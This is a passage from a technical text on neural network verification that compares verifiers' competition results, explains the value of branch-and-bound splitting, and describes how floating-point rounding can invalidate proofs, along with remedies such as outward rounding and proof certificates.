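| α,β-CROWN | Linear bounds, branch and bound, cuts | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 | 2,344 |
| Vibecheck | Linear bounds, zonotopes and stars, branch and bound | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 | 2,279 |
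| PyRAT | Zonotopes, splits on inputs or neurons | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 | 1,814 |
| NeuralSAT | Convex bounds inside a SAT-style search | 1,639 | 998 | 94 | 1,726 |
| NNV | Stars, first approximate, then exact where possible | 1,028 | 963 | 0 | 1,150 |
| CORA | Zonotopes, splits on inputs and neurons | 878 | 898 | 1 | 1,056 |
| Bright | Linear bounds, branch and bound | 1,026 | 1,022 | 0 | 1,001 |
| n2v | Stars, zonotopes and boxes | 632 | 1,045 | 0 | 985 |
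| SuperSimple | Linear bounds, no splits | 544 | 1,007 | 14 | 665 |
| ACT | Abstract bounds, branch and bound | 799 | 759 | 10 | 650 |
| nnenum | Stars with several levels of abstraction | 683 | 695 | 58 | 489 |
| SobolBox | Sampling and optimisation only | 204 | 355 | 2 | 451 |

The top four tools all combine convex bounds with splitting only where needed. NNV and nnenum, the tools closest to path enumeration, proved far fewer properties. The comparison is not entirely fair, since nnenum took part in only 13 benchmarks and ran without a GPU. But GPUs are part of why bound propagation does so well. When Zhou and colleagues replaced their GPU procedure for tightening bounds with the commercial solver Gurobi, each round took over 880 times as long, even though they stopped the solver after ten iterations.

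Vibecheck is a new tool that its team built in two months with the coding agent Claude Code. It came within 3% of the winner's score and received no penalties.

Penalties for wrong answers decided third place. On SafeNLP, a benchmark of text classifiers, NeuralSAT gave 963 correct answers and 86 wrong ones, which reduced its score there to 0. Without penalties, it would have finished ahead of PyRAT.

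The number of properties a tool refutes is a poor measure of the quality of its analysis. SuperSimple used an ordinary gradient-based attack to find 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN, but it proved only 27% as many properties.

### What splitting adds

SuperSimple is a useful baseline because it shows what convex bounds can do alone. If its attack finds no counterexample, it runs CROWN and then α-CROWN, and stops if neither proves the property. The next table compares it with α,β-CROWN. The last column counts the instances that α,β-CROWN did not settle correctly.

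| Benchmark | Network | Proved by SuperSimple | Proved by α,β-CROWN | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalBeWare | Malware classifiers, up to 1.5 million parameters | 120 | 121 | 0 |
| Distribution shift | Image generator plus digit classifier, up to 855,000 | 53 | 64 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | Collision avoidance, 13,000 | 54 | 139 | 0 |
| SafeNLP | Text classifiers, 4,000 | 161 | 418 | 0 |
| ReluSplitter | Rewritten networks, up to 625,000 | 28 | 96 | 0 |
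| YOLO | Small object detector | 8 | 66 | 6 |
| Certified training | Image classifiers trained with MTL-IBP | 0 | 27 | 22 |
| CIFAR-100 | Residual networks, up to 3.8 million | 0 | 127 | 40 |

Convex bounds were nearly enough for the malware classifiers and did well on distribution shift. SafeNLP's networks needed splitting much more, although they are the smallest in the table, with one hidden layer of 128 neurons. Their input boxes have to cover many rewordings of a sentence, and convex bounds proved fewer than half of the true properties.

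An even smaller network, with 275 parameters, comes from the lsnc benchmark on the stability of a controller. Only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved any of its 68 true properties, and both proved all of them. α,β-CROWN also proved all 18 properties of VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Some of those properties allow only one pixel to change. As in the fairness experiments with Libra, a network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify.

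ReluSplitter tests the effect of unstable neurons directly. It rewrites a network so that stable neurons become unstable while the function stays the same, the reverse of the simplifications in the previous section. The benchmark includes both the rewritten networks and the originals. SuperSimple proved 28 of the benchmark's 96 true properties, and α,β-CROWN proved all 96.

The SuperSimple baseline ran without a GPU, so some of its failures may be timeouts. The designers of the CIFAR-100 benchmark had also removed every instance that plain CROWN could prove, so the 0 in the table does not mean that convex bounds fail on most CIFAR-100 images.

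### Where both approaches fail

α,β-CROWN failed to settle 209 instances, and 190 of them come from five image benchmarks. The largest group, 77, concerns vision transformers, a type of network that also multiplies neurons with one another. These have only two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, and each colour value may change by no more than 1/255.

Certified training does not remove the problem either. In a test by that benchmark's designers, α,β-CROWN timed out on 5% of 60,000 robustness properties of six networks trained with MTL-IBP, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per property. For CIFAR-10 and changes of up to 2/255, widening the network raised its ordinary accuracy from 83.5% to 85.4%, but lowered its verified accuracy from 66.0% to 60.3% and raised timeouts from 6.6% to 14.3%. The wider network may be just as robust, but the verifier timed out too often to prove it.

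These results do not transfer directly to ordinary use. Teams can tune their settings to each benchmark, and Ladner and colleagues aim to reduce this tuning in future editions. The α,β-CROWN team also proposed or helped propose seven of the 24 benchmarks. Many of the permitted input changes are tiny. In MetaRoom, which tests object recognition when a camera moves, the movements are on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre.

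### Proofs that nobody checked

The competition credits proofs largely on trust, as SobolBox's results show. The tool samples inputs, searches for the lowest and highest outputs, and reports a proof if the range it finds satisfies the property. Its developer acknowledges that such answers are unsound because the search can miss an extreme value. The competition still credited it with 204 proofs, and it tied for first place on two benchmarks.

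ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer instances, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. This is hard to believe, because ACT proved only 35 CIFAR-100 properties while α,β-CROWN proved 127. But the designers of the transformer benchmark had removed the instances for which they found counterexamples, so there was little chance of catching a false proof. Leaving ACT out would raise α,β-CROWN's total to about 2,383 and Vibecheck's to about 2,313, but would not change the order.

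Two benchmarks test whether verification tools are sound. SoundnessBench contains counterexamples that its designers hid from standard attacks. SAT ReLU encodes logic formulas whose answers are known in advance. Even a tool with a correct algorithm can fail such tests because of rounding errors.

### How rounding invalidates a bound

The bounds in earlier sections assume exact real arithmetic. Take the network

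f = ReLU(x + 16,777,216) − 16,777,216, with x between 0.75 and 1.

The ReLU is always active, so back-substitution gives f = x and correctly proves that f ≥ 0.75 for the formula. But networks often run in single precision, a 32-bit format in which the numbers just above 16,777,216 (2^24) are 2 apart. The computer then rounds x + 16,777,216 to 16,777,216 and outputs 0 for every permitted x, so the bound does not hold for the program.

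Trained networks rarely contain such constants, but much smaller errors can be enough. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, attacked MIPVerify, the mixed-integer verifier mentioned earlier, in three steps:

1. Take an image that MIPVerify has proved robust, and darken it until the proof only just succeeds. Dimming it by a further factor of less than 10^−7 would make the proof fail.
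2. Use the verifier to find the permitted change that brings the darkened image closest to a different label.
3. Add random changes of at most 2·10^−7 per pixel, keep those that lower the correct label's lead, and repeat up to 1,000 times.

Jia and Rinard looked for images that a network misclassified although MIPVerify had ruled them out. They tested 32 MNIST and 32 CIFAR-10 images with five ways of computing the convolutions, and found such an image in 82 of the 320 cases. The result depended heavily on the implementation. The Winograd algorithm, which computes convolutions faster but with larger errors, accounted for 32 of the 82.

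The attack needs a darkened image at the edge of what the verifier can prove, so it does not show that proofs for ordinary test images are often wrong. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) looks for rounding errors that invalidate guarantees for the test images themselves.

### Does rounding affect the two approaches differently?

Loose bounds offer some protection against rounding errors. Jia and Rinard also ran CROWN, which proved 29 of the 32 original MNIST images robust but none of the darkened ones. Its convex relaxation introduces far more error than rounding does, so its bounds on the darkened images were too loose to prove robustness, regardless of rounding. A complete verifier keeps refining its bound until it just clears the threshold, so a small rounding error can change the result.

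Case splitting adds another risk, because a proof by cases is valid only if every case is. A search with a million subproblems has a million chances for a rounding error to make the tool accept a case it hasn't proved. In path enumeration, a linear-programming solver that mistakes a very thin piece of the input set for an empty one would remove real inputs from the analysis.

However, convex analysis is not safe in general. Jia and Rinard built a network whose two output scores are a neuron that stays inactive by the smallest possible margin and the constant 10^−7. CROWN proves that the neuron is always 0, so the network should always predict the second label. But CROWN merges layers whose ReLUs are always active, while the running network computes them one after another and rounds each time. Jia and Rinard found inputs on which the neuron exceeds 10^−7 in all five implementations.

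SAT ReLU may contain the same trap by accident. A counterexample in this benchmark must keep a second output at or below 0. That output is positive unless every input is 0 or 1, so its exact minimum is 0. If a verifier computes a lower bound of 10^−9, it reports that no counterexample exists, whatever the formula.

This would explain why SuperSimple received credit for 31 proofs but also 14 penalties on that benchmark. If the encoding resembles the 3-SAT network described earlier, sound triangle bounds should be unable to prove any of these instances without splitting. Setting every input to 1/2 satisfies all the clauses, and the triangles then allow the second output to be 0.

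Tsao and Talbot, in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, ran several verifiers, with the verifiers' attacks switched off, on nine SAT ReLU instances. On two of these, α,β-CROWN on a CPU and PyRAT on a GPU reported proofs, although NeuralSAT and Marabou found counterexamples. Nine instances is a small sample. In the competition, where its attack could run first, α,β-CROWN answered all 100 instances correctly. When an attack finds a counterexample, the verifier doesn't need to compute the faulty bound, so the error goes undetected.

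### Outward rounding

The standard remedy is to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that the interval always contains the exact result. In the example above, outward rounding in single precision gives the interval [16,777,216, 16,777,218] for x + 16,777,216 and [0, 2] for f. The interval for f contains the output 0, so the analysis no longer produces the false proof.

DeepZ and DeepPoly support outward rounding, but it can be slow. PyRAT offers it only on the CPU, because its GPU version uses PyTorch, which does not let a program choose the rounding direction. With outward rounding, PyRAT finished one of Tsao and Talbot's nine instances within five minutes. Their own solver, JET, rounds outward on the GPU as well. It gave no wrong answers but settled only two instances.

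Outward rounding also has to match the arithmetic of the computer that runs the network. In the example, a verifier that uses 64-bit numbers can represent the sums exactly and obtains f in [0.75, 1]. This is correct for real arithmetic, but the 32-bit network still outputs 0. Jia and Rinard therefore ask developers of sound verifiers to state which implementations their results cover. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity also make this distinction in *No soundness in the real world* (2025), where they build networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and behave differently once deployed.

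Jia and Rinard argue that a safety margin, such as proving robustness for changes of 0.1 but promising it only for 0.09999, is not a guarantee, because nobody has shown that the margin exceeds the numerical error, and an attacker can enlarge the error by scaling the network's scores. Restricting the network to coarse numbers is more reliable. If all activations are multiples of s and all weights are multiples of t, every exact sum of products is a multiple of s·t. Rounding the computed sum to the nearest multiple then removes the error, as long as the error is less than half of s·t. However, this requires a quantised network, and researchers know less about how to train and verify those robustly.

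### Checking the rules and the proofs

Rounding is not the only source of false proofs, since the analyser may also apply a wrong rule. ConstraintFlow, a small programming language for writing abstract domains and transformers, addresses this. The designer writes down each transformer, and a solver checks that it is sound for all possible bounds. For the upper side of the triangle, the solver has to show that

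max(0, x) ≤ u·(x − l)/(u − l) whenever l ≤ x ≤ u and l < 0 < u.

If the designer forgets to subtract l and writes u·x/(u − l), the solver can return the counterexample l = −1, u = 1, x = 1, where the supposed upper bound is 0.5 and the ReLU outputs 1. This check runs once per transformer, so it adds no time to later analyses. However, it tests the rule in real arithmetic, so it does not cover rounding errors when the analyser applies the rule.

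Proof certificates allow a separate program to check each individual result. In the second example network, β-CROWN's multipliers ruled out the subproblem with a1 ≥ 1 and a2 ≥ 1. A certificate for this result consists of the multipliers 1, 1 and 2 for three quantities that cannot be negative there: a1 − 1, a2 − 1 and x1 + 1. Since a1 + a2 = −2·x1 − 1, the weighted sum is

(a1 − 1) + (a2 − 1) + 2·(x1 + 1) = −1.

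A sum of non-negative quantities cannot be −1, so the checker only has to add up the terms, which it can do with exact fractions. The check does not depend on how the verifier found the multipliers or rounded its calculations. For a complete proof, the checker also confirms that the splits cover the whole input set.

Marabou can already produce such certificates, and Ladner and colleagues name mandatory proofs as a long-term goal for the competition. The difficulty is size, because every final subproblem needs its own certificate and some of the searches described earlier went through more than a hundred million subproblems. Even an exact certificate applies only to the network in real arithmetic, so rounding in the deployed program needs a separate argument.
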